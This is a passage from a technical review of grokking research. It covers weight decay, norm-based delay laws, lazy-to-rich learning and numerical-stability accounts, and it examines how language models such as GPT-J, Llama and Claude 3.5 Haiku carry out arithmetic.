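In these results, "grokking" means any delay, and a size counts as consistent only if all ten seeds show one. In the 24 combinations of prime and width that the team checked on different hardware, the shortest delay among the seeds was between 0 and 16 epochs, far shorter than the thousands of steps in the best-known runs. At the largest prime, 30 of 190 runs still had a delay. The team also measured training accuracy with dropout on and test accuracy with it off, which tends to make delays look shorter.

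The evidence on weight decay is weaker still. Song and Ye varied its strength across six primes, but could locate both the crossing and the start of grokking in only 19 of 42 cases. In those cases, knowing the crossing point did not improve predictions of the start of grokking that already used the prime and the weight decay.

The circuit that forms first isn't always the one the network ends up with. A network far above the critical size can be large enough to memorize its training data quickly and still learn the general rule in the end.

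### The link to double descent

Test error can also follow a pattern called double descent as networks get larger. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) describes the usual form, in which test error first falls as weights are added, then rises as the network becomes more able to overfit, and can fall again beyond the size at which the network fits the training set perfectly. A similar curve can appear during the training of a single network.

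Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, argue that grokking and double descent have the same cause. In their account, a network learns several patterns at different speeds. A quick heuristic works on some test examples, a somewhat slower pattern overfits, and the slowest one generalizes well and eventually prevails. Each pattern's success on the training examples follows an S-shaped curve,

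$$p(t) = \frac{\gamma}{1+e^{-s(t-b)}},$$

where γ is the largest share of examples it can get right, s is its learning speed and b is the time at which it is halfway there. With a strong heuristic, test accuracy rises, dips and rises again. With a very weak one, it stays low until the slow pattern takes over, as in grokking. Changing only the γ values of the heuristic and the slow pattern turns one curve into the other.

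The team found a small heuristic of this kind in modular division. Early in training, networks learn that zero divided by anything is zero, which raises test accuracy slightly above chance. Accuracy on the other test examples then falls below chance. For a nonzero dividend, each possible answer is right for exactly one divisor, so an answer seen in training with that dividend is always wrong on its test examples. A network that favors the answers it has already seen with a dividend therefore does worse than chance.

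Davies and colleagues also propose that making a network larger has effects similar to training it for longer. If so, grokking should appear across trained networks as their size increases. They trained transformers of different widths on division modulo 97 for 400,000 steps each. Small networks learned neither the training set nor the rule, medium ones fitted only the training set, and large ones also generalized. The researchers call this pattern model-wise grokking.

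The S-shaped curves show that one mechanism could produce both effects, but a model with this many adjustable values can fit many learning curves. Huang and colleagues, whose results include model-wise grokking, say the proposed equivalence of model size and training time still needed to be tested empirically. They instead use the four kinds of training to explain double descent.

With 2,600 examples, their networks' test accuracy rose with width, then fell to zero at widths of 24 to 40 and rose again in wider networks. The narrowest networks couldn't store all the data and had to learn part of the rule. Medium-width networks could store all of it, and with so little data, that was more efficient than learning the rule. The widest networks needed less data to generalize and partly recovered the rule. With 3,000 examples, accuracy dipped between widths 28 and 36 but didn't fall to zero, and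 with 4,000 or 5,000 it didn't dip.

Huang and colleagues then predicted from this explanation that a harder rule would raise the critical size, so double descent would appear with more data. To test this, they replaced a + b with (a + b)² modulo 113 and kept the dataset at 3,000 examples. As predicted, the dip became deeper, and test accuracy fell to zero at width 24. This is stronger evidence than a fit to existing curves, although it comes from one new task.

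In Song and Ye's experiments, small networks learned the rule before they could have memorized the data, while larger ones memorized first. This is also evidence against a strict equivalence between size and training time, because a larger network that was only faster would learn the same things in the same order as a smaller one.

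## Is weight decay what drives the switch?

Weight decay has two roles in the explanations so far. Varma and colleagues argue that it favors the circuit that needs a smaller weight norm. Tian and Pracher and colleagues argue that it preserves some training error, so the hidden layer keeps learning. If either role is essential, the length of the delay should depend predictably on weight decay, and networks trained without it should keep relying on memorized answers.

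### A clock set by weight decay

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, derive the delay from how fast weight decay shrinks the weights. Their argument starts when the network has fitted its training pairs. The training loss is then almost flat, so weight decay is the only force left. At each step it multiplies every weight by $1-\eta\lambda$, where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of weight decay. The norm therefore shrinks exponentially until it reaches the level of the generalizing solution. If V is the squared norm, this takes about

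$$T_{\text{grok}} - T_{\text{mem}} \approx \frac{1}{\gamma}\,\ln\frac{V_{\text{mem}}}{V_{\text{post}}}$$

steps, where γ is the share of V that disappears per step. The team measures $V_{\text{mem}}$ when training accuracy passes 99%, and $V_{\text{post}}$ after the network has generalized. As in the theory by Pracher and colleagues, the wait is inversely proportional to weight decay. Doubling $V_{\text{mem}}$ only adds a fixed number of steps. The theorem gives the delay only up to a constant factor.

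The predicted delay can be checked against the results for addition modulo 97. The team trained one-layer transformers on half the addition table with η = 0.001 and λ = 1. Averaged over seven seeds, the squared norm was 4,297 at memorization and 307 after generalization, a ratio of about 14, whose natural logarithm is 2.64. Dividing this by the experiment's fitted rate of 0.00145 gives a delay of 1,820 steps, but the measured delay was 950. The paper's table lists a prediction of 1,322 steps, which corresponds to a rate of 0.002, as do its predictions for the other six moduli.

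Weight decay alone would shrink the squared norm at a rate of 0.002, because the squared norm shrinks by 0.2% when every weight shrinks by 0.1%. Truong and colleagues instead compare their fitted rate with 0.001 and conclude that AdamW, their adaptive optimizer, speeds up the shrinking by about 40%. But the fitted rate is below 0.002, so it doesn't support that conclusion.

The measured delay is not proportional to the logarithm across the seven moduli, so correcting the constant would not make the predictions match. Between p = 53 and p = 127, the logarithm falls by a factor of 1.7 and the measured delay by a factor of 3.6. The reported correlation of 0.91 between measured and predicted delays shows only that they fall together.

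The formula fits better when the strength of weight decay varies. All 40 runs with λ between 0.1 and 1 generalized. If weight decay alone determines the delay, multiplying the delay by λ and dividing by the logarithm should give 500 steps. The averages at the four strengths were 625, 530, 447 and 434, a good match for a formula with no adjustable parameters.

Changing the learning rate should have a similar effect, since a lower rate also slows the shrinking. But when Truong and colleagues cut the rate 20-fold, the time to generalize rose about 120-fold, from 840 to 100,350 steps. Pracher and colleagues had found a relationship much closer to the expected one on their larger grids. At the lowest learning rates in Truong and colleagues' runs, most of the delay must have had another cause, perhaps the slow growth of the rule itself.

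At λ = 0.01 and below, no run generalized within 15,000 steps. Truong and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a gap between the two norms, but $V_{\text{post}}$ in a failed run isn't the norm of a generalizing solution. If the logarithm were about 2, as in the successful runs, the wait at λ = 0.01 would be around 100,000 steps, so these runs were probably too short to test the formula.

The team also turned the formula into a forecast of the delay that a researcher can make about 100 steps after memorization. Over 60 seeds, the forecasts were off by 34.6% on average, and nearly all were too long. The delays varied by only about 19% between seeds, so guessing the average delay every time would have been more accurate.

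The derivation also assumes that a network generalizes once its norm has fallen far enough, so it describes how long the switch takes but doesn't explain why it happens. In a simple ReLU network without biases, shrinking all the weights by the same factor makes every logit smaller but doesn't change any answers, so something else has to build the rule while the norm falls.

### Sparse parity with no delay

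Truong and colleagues also prove, under the same assumptions, that a delay is possible only if the memorizing solution has the larger norm. They regard their results on sparse parity as confirmation. In 15 runs with 20, 30 or 40 bits, their two-layer networks learned the training and test examples at about the same time. The squared norm rose during training, from 116 to 202 on average with 40 bits.

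Merrill and colleagues found clear grokking on the same task with 40 bits, so the difference must come from the setup. They used 1,000 training examples, which a network with 1,000 neurons can quickly store, while Truong and colleagues describe their data as abundant. With more examples to store, a network may find the three relevant bits before it has memorized much. Huang and colleagues also saw no delay and a rising norm in networks that had more data than they could store. The amount of data is therefore the most likely explanation, though the Merrill and Truong studies also used different training settings.

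The parity runs are a weak test of the theorem because they showed no delay in generalization. Only a run with such a delay, in which the memorizing solution did not have the larger norm, could contradict the theorem.

### Networks that generalize without weight decay

Weight decay isn't strictly necessary for the switch. In the earliest experiments, the best-known run by Power and colleagues generalized without any. Varma and colleagues acknowledge such cases, but add that grokking without weight decay is slower and often much harder to produce.

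Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026), in *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, found settings where it is easy. They trained one-layer transformers on 30% of the addition table modulo 113 for up to 50,000 epochs. Besides weight decay, they varied three features of the network:

- After each step of its computation, the network could rescale the list of numbers it passes on to a length of 1.
- It could rescale the output weights for each candidate answer to a length of 1.
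- It could multiply its logits by 10.

They tried all 16 combinations with ten seeds each. The table counts the runs that passed 95% test accuracy, adding together the runs with and without the logit multiplier:

| Internal values rescaled | Output weights rescaled | Without weight decay | With weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| No | Yes | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Yes | No | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
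| Yes | Yes | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The 19 successful runs without weight decay needed about 1,100 epochs on average. Only two of the ten ordinary networks with weight decay succeeded, after about 44,000 epochs.

With both kinds of rescaling, each logit is 1 or 10 times the cosine of an angle, so the margin between two answers can't exceed 2 or 20, however large the weights are. If either kind is missing, the network can keep lowering its loss by enlarging its logits. A limit on the logits therefore seems able to replace weight decay. The limit also keeps the training loss above zero. With a multiplier of 1 and 113 possible answers, the loss can't fall below about 2.8.

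Hampton and colleagues caution that rescaling the internal values changes both their geometry and the size of the logits, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. It is also unclear whether these networks ever switched from one circuit to another. Truong and colleagues describe a related design by Alper Yıldırım (2026) that generalized immediately without weight decay, with no period of memorization. If the same happened here, there was no memorizing circuit to replace.

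Weight decay may also help a network keep the rule. Hampton and colleagues trained 25 ordinary two-layer networks with weight decay, and 25 others without it that used all three features and started with waves in their embeddings. All 50 reached more than 95% test accuracy. Most of the ordinary networks later fell below that level, usually along with a drop in training accuracy, but 23 were above it at the end. The other networks fell below it less often, but five finished there while still getting every training pair right, so they had lost at least part of the rule and kept the stored answers. Because the two designs also differ in many other ways, this result is only weak evidence that weight decay helps.

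### Does a rising norm refute the efficiency account?

The 2025 workshop paper *When Data Falls Short* reports grokking without weight decay, while the weight norm rises steadily. It concludes that Nanda's cleanup account and Varma's efficiency account are both wrong about what drives the transition.

The experiments use distillation, in which one network (the student) learns partly by copying the output probabilities of another (the teacher). The teacher was a one-layer transformer that had grokked addition or subtraction modulo 113. The student learned the same operation modulo 107. The modulus comes after the two numbers and the operator in the input. The student copied the teacher's output at the operator, so what it learned there could not depend on the modulus.

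Students trained with a teacher on 30% of their table generalized quickly with or without weight decay. Without a teacher, only the networks with weight decay generalized within 15,000 iterations. On 20% of the table, networks without a teacher failed to generalize even after 30,000 iterations. Students with a teacher succeeded, although weight decay still improved their final accuracy. The norm rose throughout training in the students without weight decay.

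These results refute the idea that the norm has to fall before a network can generalize. They are much weaker evidence against efficiency, because efficiency is about the relative norms of two circuits that produce the same logits, and the paper compares each student's norm with its own norm at the start of training.

Without weight decay, nothing opposes the growth of the logits, so a network's norm should rise whichever circuit produces them, even if the rule is more efficient than memorization. Suppose the rule needs a norm of 1 for each unit of logit, while memorization needs 2. A network starts with a norm of 5, memorizes its training pairs with a logit of 5, and ends up using the rule with a logit of 15. Its norm rises from 5 to 10 to 15, whereas memorization would have needed a norm of 30 for the final logit.

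The loss function adds to the problem because it strongly pushes the network to enlarge its weights. The team used StableMax, which replaces the exponential $e^x$ in the formula for probabilities with $x+1$ for positive logits and $1/(1-x)$ for negative ones. These functions change much more slowly than the exponential. With 113 answers, StableMax needs a margin of about 300 to reach the loss that the usual formula gives at a margin of 10.

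The teacher also complicates the comparison because it already computes sums, so it can provide information about the rule that an ordinary network has to learn without help. Matching a list of probabilities for each pair probably also makes memorization harder. Without a teacher, networks trained on 30% of the table succeeded only with weight decay.

A proper test would compare norms at equal logits, as Varma and colleagues did for networks trained with weight decay. If the student networks had larger norms than memorizing networks with the same logits, that would be strong evidence against the efficiency account.

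### Large weights and lazy learning

Several other accounts explain the delay by how far the weights have to move. If a network's output is the product of two weights, and both are 100, adding 0.01 to each raises the output by 2, whereas weights of 1 would each have to grow by 73% for the same increase. A network with large initial weights can thus fit its training data while its neurons respond to their inputs almost exactly as they did before training. Researchers call this lazy learning, or the kernel regime. In rich learning, the neurons' responses change, for example into clean waves.

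Liu, Michaud and Tegmark produced grokking on tasks other than arithmetic in *Omnigrok* (2022) by starting with large weights. The network memorizes quickly, and regularization then takes a long time to bring the weight norm down to a "Goldilocks zone" where the network generalizes. Varma and colleagues accept this explanation for such tasks, where they think large weights cause the slow learning that grokking requires, but they expect a different cause in modular addition.

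*Grokking vs. Learning* gives some reason to doubt that weight decay drives the switch, since smaller initial weights removed the delay before generalization on addition modulo 113. But a small initial norm doesn't always remove the delay, because networks that started with the same norm as the lottery ticket still generalized late.

In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar and colleagues (2024) used plain gradient descent, without weight decay, to train a two-layer network to compute a polynomial. The network first fitted the training data with its initial features (lazy learning). It learned better features only when the training loss was already low, so the test loss fell late. The delay depends on how poorly the initial features suit the task and on a factor that multiplies the network's output; a larger factor makes learning lazier.

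The experiments by Hampton and colleagues only partly support this prediction. In networks with both kinds of rescaling and weight decay, increasing the logit multiplier from 10 to 50 delayed generalization from 820 to 5,480 epochs. In networks without rescaling, increasing it from 1 to 10 made generalization happen earlier.

Mohamadi and colleagues (2024) explain why a lazy network should fail on modular addition in particular. Their theorem in *Why Do You Grok?* applies to models that treat all input symbols alike at the start. While such a model learns lazily, it can't reach a low error on the whole table unless it has seen at least a constant share of all pairs, however large the modulus is. They also prove that two-layer networks with squaring neurons can generalize from a smaller share, one that shrinks as the modulus grows, if they fit the training pairs exactly and no weight is too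 large. Between these two amounts, a network has enough data to generalize but can't do so until it stops learning lazily. The theorem doesn't cover how long that takes.

In *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, Lyu and colleagues (2024) come closest to the efficiency account. An implicit bias is a tendency of training to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. Lyu and colleagues prove that when a network has large initial weights and a small weight decay, training stays near the lazy solution for a long time, then moves sharply to one with a large margin relative to its norm or, in regression, a small norm. The delay is proportional to the logarithm of the initial scale, divided by the weight decay, so it is the same kind of delay as in the norm-separation law.

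A large margin for a given norm is almost the same as efficiency. Morwani and colleagues proved that for modular addition, on the full table and with a particular norm, the solution with the largest margin consists of waves. Lyu's result therefore supports much of what Varma and colleagues claim, and it doesn't require dividing the network into two circuits.

### Spikes and rounding errors

Two further accounts concern what goes wrong when a network trains for a long time with almost no loss. *The Slingshot Mechanism* (Thilak et al., 2022) describes one such problem. An adaptive optimizer divides each step by the recent size of the gradient. When the loss is nearly zero, the gradients are tiny, so a small disturbance can cause a large step. The training loss spikes, the weights jump, and training settles again. Without weight decay, Thilak and colleagues saw grokking almost only around the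 start of these spikes.

Spikes aren't always necessary for the switch. Varma and colleagues report that most of their experiments had none, and Kumar's network generalized late with plain gradient descent, which doesn't divide by the gradient's size. Spikes may still be how some networks switch from memorizing to generalizing without weight decay.

In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto and colleagues (2025) point to rounding as a reason networks without weight decay can fail to grok. Computers usually train networks with numbers that have about seven significant digits, so adding 0.00000001 to 1 gives 1. With 113 possible answers and a margin above about 21, the wrong answers add so little to the softmax sum that the probability of the right answer rounds to exactly 1. The loss and its gradient are then zero, and learning stops once this happens on every training pair.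 Networks without weight decay reach this point because their logits keep growing. Prieto and colleagues developed StableMax to prevent this, and their networks could then grok without regularization.

The rescaling experiments fit this account well. Without weight decay, all 60 runs whose logits could grow freely failed, while 19 of the 20 whose margin was capped at 20 succeeded. But rounding can't be the whole explanation, because the networks in *When Data Falls Short* used StableMax, and those trained on 30% of the table without a teacher still needed weight decay to generalize in the time allowed.

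The accounts make different predictions:

| Account | Needs two circuits? | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit efficiency | Yes | A network returns to memorization when its dataset becomes too small |
| *Omnigrok* | No | Starting in the right range of norms removes the delay |
| Lazy to rich learning | No | The output scale changes the delay even without weight decay |
| Early and late biases | No | The transition is sharp, and its timing depends on initial scale and weight decay |
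| Mohamadi's theorem | No | A lazy network needs a fixed share of the table at every modulus |
| Slingshots | No | Without weight decay, preventing the spikes prevents grokking |
| Rounding errors | No | A numerically stable loss allows grokking without weight decay |

Six of these accounts work without two circuits, but they don't rule them out. A lazy fit is one way to memorize, and it could remain in the weights while waves develop. Ungrokking is harder for some of them to explain. A network that has learned waves is no longer lazy, so the move from lazy to rich learning doesn't explain why it would return to memorization when trained further on a small subset of the data. Lyu's late bias could explain this, because removing examples can change which solution has the largest margin for its norm.

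### What would refute the efficiency account?

Varma and colleagues concede that their explanation is incomplete, though they don't think it is wrong. It relies on weight decay, and grokking can happen without weight decay. They speculate that at least one other effect, such as an implicit bias of gradient descent, also favors the generalizing circuit, and that the speed of the transition depends on the sum of this effect and weight decay.

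In a broad class of networks, training tends to increase the margin relative to the norm of the weights once the network has fitted its data, even without weight decay. Lyu and Li proved this in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019). The effect is slow under plain gradient descent because the gradient shrinks roughly as $e^{-m}$, where m is the margin. At a margin of 20, the gradient is about 22,000 times smaller than at a margin of 10. This may explain why grokking without weight decay is possible but takes so long.

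If the two effects simply add, the delay should be roughly proportional to

$$\frac{1}{r + c\lambda},$$

where r is the strength of the implicit effect and cλ that of weight decay. As weight decay gets weaker, the delay should level off at a large but finite value. If weight decay were the only cause, the delay would grow without limit. To tell these apart, researchers would need runs much longer than the 15,000 steps and 50,000 epochs after which Truong and colleagues and Hampton and colleagues stopped, as well as a loss that doesn't fail through rounding.

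A delay that levels off would still be weak evidence for efficiency, because slingshots or late feature learning could also produce it. An unspecified second effect can account for almost any result. The reply becomes testable if it requires this effect to favor the circuit that needs less norm to produce the same logits.

One test would be to repeat Varma's efficiency measurements without weight decay. If networks reliably switched to the rule even when it needed a larger parameter norm than memorization to produce the same logits, efficiency could not be the reason for the switch.

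Researchers could also test this with ungrokking, by taking a network that has learned the rule and continuing to train it without weight decay on a subset of the data smaller than the critical size. If there is an implicit preference for efficient circuits, test accuracy should eventually fall, as it does with weight decay. If accuracy stayed high even after very long training, that would count against the reply. A shorter run wouldn't be enough, because the implicit effect may be weak.

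## Do lookup and general procedures coexist in language models?

A network that has learned the rule for modular addition doesn't need to memorize anything else. Language models have to learn both rules and facts that can't be derived from a rule, such as a person's year of birth. A general procedure in a language model may therefore have to work with stored information. Questions that combine two facts are a simple way to study this.

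### Two-step facts

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained eight-layer transformers from scratch on a task much like Du and colleagues' two-step questions. Basic facts, such as "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", combine into two-step facts, such as "Barack's wife was born in 1964". Michelle, who links the two basic facts, is the bridge entity.

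The facts were random. In the main experiment, each of 2,000 entities had 20 basic facts, for a total of 40,000. The network saw all of them in training, along with some of the two-step facts. A network can fit the two-step facts by storing each one separately or by looking up its two basic facts in turn.

The network grokked when the training set had 7.2 two-step facts for every basic fact. Training accuracy passed 99% after about 14,000 steps, when accuracy on unseen two-step facts had not yet exceeded 9.2%. Accuracy on the unseen facts approached 100% after about 50 times as many steps.

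The team used causal tracing to find out how the network produced its answers. They ran the network on a question and recorded its internal values. Then they ran it on a slightly different question with a different answer, copied one internal value from the second run into the first, and checked whether the first answer changed. They measured how much the answer depends on that value by the share of 300 training examples in which the answer changed. They also read the middle layers by applying the network's output step to them, as Du and colleagues did.

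After grokking, the model uses a generalizing circuit that consists of two lookups. The lower layers look up the first fact and produce the bridge entity by layer 5. The upper layers then use the bridge entity and the second relation to look up the answer.

Before grokking, the bridge entity was readable at layer 5, but changing it had very little effect on the answer. Wang, Yue and colleagues infer that the network was mostly retrieving a stored answer directly from the question. They identified the memorizing circuit by elimination, as in modular addition, rather than by tracing it directly.

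### Why the ratio mattered more than the size

The number of two-step facts per basic fact strongly affected how soon the network generalized. At a ratio of 18, the network reached 96.7% accuracy on unseen two-step facts before it finished fitting the training set. When the team added more entities but kept the ratio fixed, the accuracy curves hardly changed when plotted against passes through the data. They conclude that the distribution of the training data, not its size, determines whether grokking occurs.

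Circuit efficiency can explain this. With A basic facts and a ratio of φ, the memorizing circuit has to store

$$A + \varphi A$$

facts. The generalizing circuit stores at most 2A, because the upper layers need their own copy of the basic facts. Leaving out the 5% of basic facts that the team kept out of the two-step questions, A is 38,000. At a ratio of 7.2, the memorizing circuit then stores about 312,000 facts, compared with at most 76,000 for the generalizing one. Adding entities increases both numbers in proportion, so neither circuit gains an advantage.

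This is a problem for the idea of a fixed critical dataset size, but not for the efficiency account behind it. Unlike the rule for modular addition, the general procedure here has to store facts, so the storage it needs also grows with the number of entities. Stronger weight decay also made the networks generalize sooner, as the efficiency account predicts. However, the team counted facts and didn't measure parameter norms, so they have not shown that the generalizing circuit needs smaller weights.

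The experiment also can't separate the effect of the ratio from the effect of the share of possible two-step facts that appear in the training set. Each basic fact leads to an entity with about 19 usable facts, so a ratio of 7.2 covers about 38% of the possible two-step facts, and a ratio of 18 covers about 95%.

### A general procedure with gaps

The network did not succeed on all unseen combinations. For the 5% of basic facts that never appeared in a two-step training example, accuracy on two-step questions stayed at zero, even after 2 million training steps, although the network could reproduce each of these facts individually.

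The two-lookup circuit explains the failure. Training pushes the upper layers to store a fact only if some training example uses it as the second step. The team confirmed that layer 5 still contained the right bridge entity and the second relation on the failed questions, so the problem was in the second lookup. When they made the first four layers share their weights with the last four, the network began to answer these questions too, though this took much longer than for the others.

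A second task didn't have this problem. The network had to compare two entities, for example by age, and it learned to look up both ages at the same time in the lower layers. One copy of each fact was enough, and the network also handled facts it had never seen in a comparison.

"Works on unseen inputs" can therefore mean different things. An ordinary test set of unseen combinations would have shown nearly perfect accuracy on two-step questions without revealing that the procedure covered only some of the facts.

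### Storing wrong answers in small deviations

Du and colleagues found that their transformers replace a computed answer with a stored wrong one in the last layers. They then looked for where the four-digit addition network stored these exceptions.

Du and colleagues compared the trained network with an early checkpoint that still gave the true sums. One training example gave 3536 + 4028 as 6108 instead of 7564. At the checkpoint, the neuron that mattered most for this example was strongly active for sums from 2,000 to 4,000 and from 7,000 to 9,000. In the trained network, it was still active in roughly the same ranges, but its activation on this one example had dropped from 2.07 to 0.18. They use the term "outlier heuristic" for this case, in which the neuron keeps its general pattern except on one input.

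They tested this by running the trained network with neuron activations copied from the early checkpoint. Doing this in the higher layers sharply reduced support for the stored wrong answers but barely affected addition on unseen pairs. Unlike frequency filtering, this method doesn't require knowing the rule in advance to separate the two functions. But it needs a checkpoint in which the network could already generalize and had not yet memorized the exceptions. A network that groks memorizes first, so it may never have such a checkpoint.

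The stored answers for the exceptions also depended on more than one part of the input. Some attention heads read the thousands digits of the two numbers and others read the hundreds digits. Disabling either group harmed the stored answers by about the same amount. Disabling the thousands-digit heads damaged ordinary addition badly, more than it harmed the stored answers, but disabling the hundreds-digit heads had only a mild effect on addition. Du and colleagues conclude that the network spreads each memory over many signals rather than using one exact key to find it.

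When the researchers supplied the correct first digit of the answer, the network bypassed the memorized answer and completed the rest of the true sum almost perfectly, even though it had only ever seen a wrong sum for that pair of numbers.

A model with the architecture of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, also had the true answer in its early layers and a stored one in later layers. Because the team had reset its weights and trained it only on the addition task, this shows that the result holds in a larger network, but not whether it holds in a model that has already learned to add from ordinary text. Only 2 to 10% of the labels in these experiments were wrong, compared with 80% in some of Liu and Lu's networks.

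### Do pretrained models use a clock?

Pretrained language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) tested three of them on all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% of the sums right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2%, and Llama3.1-8B got 98.0%.

The researchers found that the models represent a number a by combining a straight line with several circles:

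$$a,\quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \quad\text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100.$$

They call this shape a generalized helix. The circle with T = 10 tracks the last digit, and the one with T = 2 tracks whether the number is even. These frequencies fit the decimal system, whereas in modular addition they vary with the random initialization. The line is useful because ordinary addition doesn't wrap around. It distinguishes 95 from 195, which all four circles put in the same place.

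To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark copied the model's internal value for a number from one addition problem into another. At the best layer, copying the whole value raised the logit of the corresponding answer by 8.34. Copying only the part that fits the helix raised it by 7.21, while copying the part that fits a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the helix is not just a curve flexible enough to fit anything.

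They propose that the models add by rotation, as in the Clock algorithm. In GPT-J, attention heads first bring the helices for a and b to the position of the equals sign. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for a + b, and later layers turn it into logits. About 1% of the neurons were enough to complete 80% of the prompts.

Kantamneni and Tegmark show that the helix for a + b appears and affects the answer, but they could not isolate the central step, how the neurons compute it. They expect that the neurons use trigonometric identities, and they allow that the Clock may be one of several methods the models use together. GPT-J is also less accurate than small networks trained on modular addition, which reach 100%, so it uses at best a noisy version of the algorithm.

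*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) also found waves, but it reported that attention layers mainly handle the modular parts of the answer, such as whether it is even, while the layers of neurons mainly estimate its size. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that neurons did most of the computation in GPT-J and attention mainly moved information. The earlier paper analyzed a GPT-2 model with extra training on arithmetic, which may explain the difference.

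### Or a bag of heuristics?

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, they argue that the models rely on a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules that each slightly raise the logits of plausible answers, rather than on a robust algorithm or memorization.

When Llama3-8B solves 226 − 68, one of the neurons it uses is active whenever a result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons are active when the first number is even, or when the result has a particular remainder after division by some number. More of these neurons raise the logit of 158 than of any other number, although none of them identifies 158 on its own.

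The team found that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for most of the model's arithmetic. They then classified 91% of the important neurons in the middle and later layers by type of heuristic. Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the problems that the heuristic covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy on other problems fell less. Most answers stayed correct because other heuristics still supported them.

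On average, slightly more heuristics applied to the problems Llama3-8B got wrong than to those it solved, so a lack of applicable heuristics doesn't explain its errors. But the heuristics' combined support for the right answer was slightly weaker on the problems it got wrong.

The team also looked for a switch between mechanisms during training, using checkpoints that Pythia's developers had published, and found none. The heuristics developed gradually from step 23,000, the first checkpoint they examined with good arithmetic, until training ended at step 143,000. At every checkpoint, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero. This is good evidence that no separate mechanism produced the model's arithmetic during that period. It doesn't rule out that Pythia relied on stored sums before step 23,000, when it was still bad at arithmetic.

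### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Researchers at Anthropic traced a single sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's production models, using the method described in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). They trained millions of features to substitute for the model's neurons. These features are active on few inputs and often have a recognizable meaning. The researchers then mapped which features influence which others on a given prompt, and tested the map by changing the features' activity in the original model.

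The map for 36 + 59 has parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer, combining "near 36" and "near 60" into "near 92". Another works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. These two results are enough to determine the answer, because 95 is the only number from 88 to 97 that ends in 5.

The tests mostly confirmed that the paths are separate. When the team suppressed the features for a first number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which was still about the right size but had the last digit of 9 + 9. When they suppressed the features for the 9 instead, the model answered 91, although by the same logic it should have answered 92.

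Between the inputs and the sum are what Ameisen and colleagues call lookup table features, such as one for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". They explain why the model needs this step. Suppose a neuron receives a contribution u(a) from one number and v(b) from the other, and is active when u(a) + v(b) is positive. To detect every sum of 5, it must be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, so

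$$[u(1)+v(4)] + [u(2)+v(3)] > 0.$$

But the same four terms can be regrouped as

$$[u(1)+v(3)] + [u(2)+v(4)] > 0,$$

so the neuron must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which don't add up to 5. No neuron of this kind can detect a sum in one step. The model first detects particular combinations of inputs and then pools them.

These lookup features store a table of last digits that the model can reuse outside addition problems, rather than answers to particular training examples such as 36 + 59. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found the feature for 6 and 9 active in text that contains no explicit addition. In one case, the model was predicting the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the team replaced the feature with the one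 for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it had added 36 and 59 did not match the method the researchers had traced. When they asked, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

### How far do these descriptions agree?

Much of the disagreement between the Clock and the bag of heuristics comes from what each team examined. Kantamneni and Tegmark started with how the models represent numbers, while Nikankin and colleagues started with what individual neurons respond to. A neuron that follows a wave with period T = 10 is active for certain last digits, so the first team can describe it as part of a clock and the second as a heuristic about remainders. The choice of models can't explain the disagreement, because both teams analyzed GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B.

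Ameisen and colleagues found heuristics of the kind that Nikankin and colleagues describe. They also regard their rough and precise paths as consistent with calculations on several circles that combine at the end. But some important features, such as those for sums that begin with the digits 95, don't fit the wave description. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last layers.

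All three accounts therefore describe partial results, some about size and some about remainders, that combine in the logits. They differ on whether one procedure produces these results. "Algorithm" would be a fair name if the neurons in GPT-J's middle layers rotate the helix by a single method that works for every pair, but "heuristics" would be better if different groups of neurons handle different ranges and digits, and the helix for a + b is only the sum of their outputs. To find out, researchers would need to isolate the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not.

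The newest model studied, Claude 3.5 Haiku, dates from October 2024, so none of this evidence comes from a current model. The open models in these studies process each number in the test problems as one symbol. Both Nikankin and colleagues and Kantamneni and Tegmark expect models that process digits separately to require different steps.

### Between storage and a full algorithm

In modular addition, Varma and colleagues could assume that a network has only two important options, a lookup table and the complete rule. Ordinary addition offers more. Here are three ways to add two numbers from 0 to 99:

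| Method | What the network stores | Where it works |
|---|---|---|
| Store every pair | 10,000 answers | Only on stored pairs |
| Combine a rough size with the last digit | 100 last-digit results and a way to estimate size | Wherever the estimate is close enough |
| Add column by column and carry | 100 one-digit sums and a procedure | Numbers of any length |

The middle method contains a lookup table, but it gives right answers on unseen pairs, so it isn't a memorizing circuit in the sense of the earlier sections. Column addition also contains a lookup table. The methods differ in how many problems each stored entry helps to solve.

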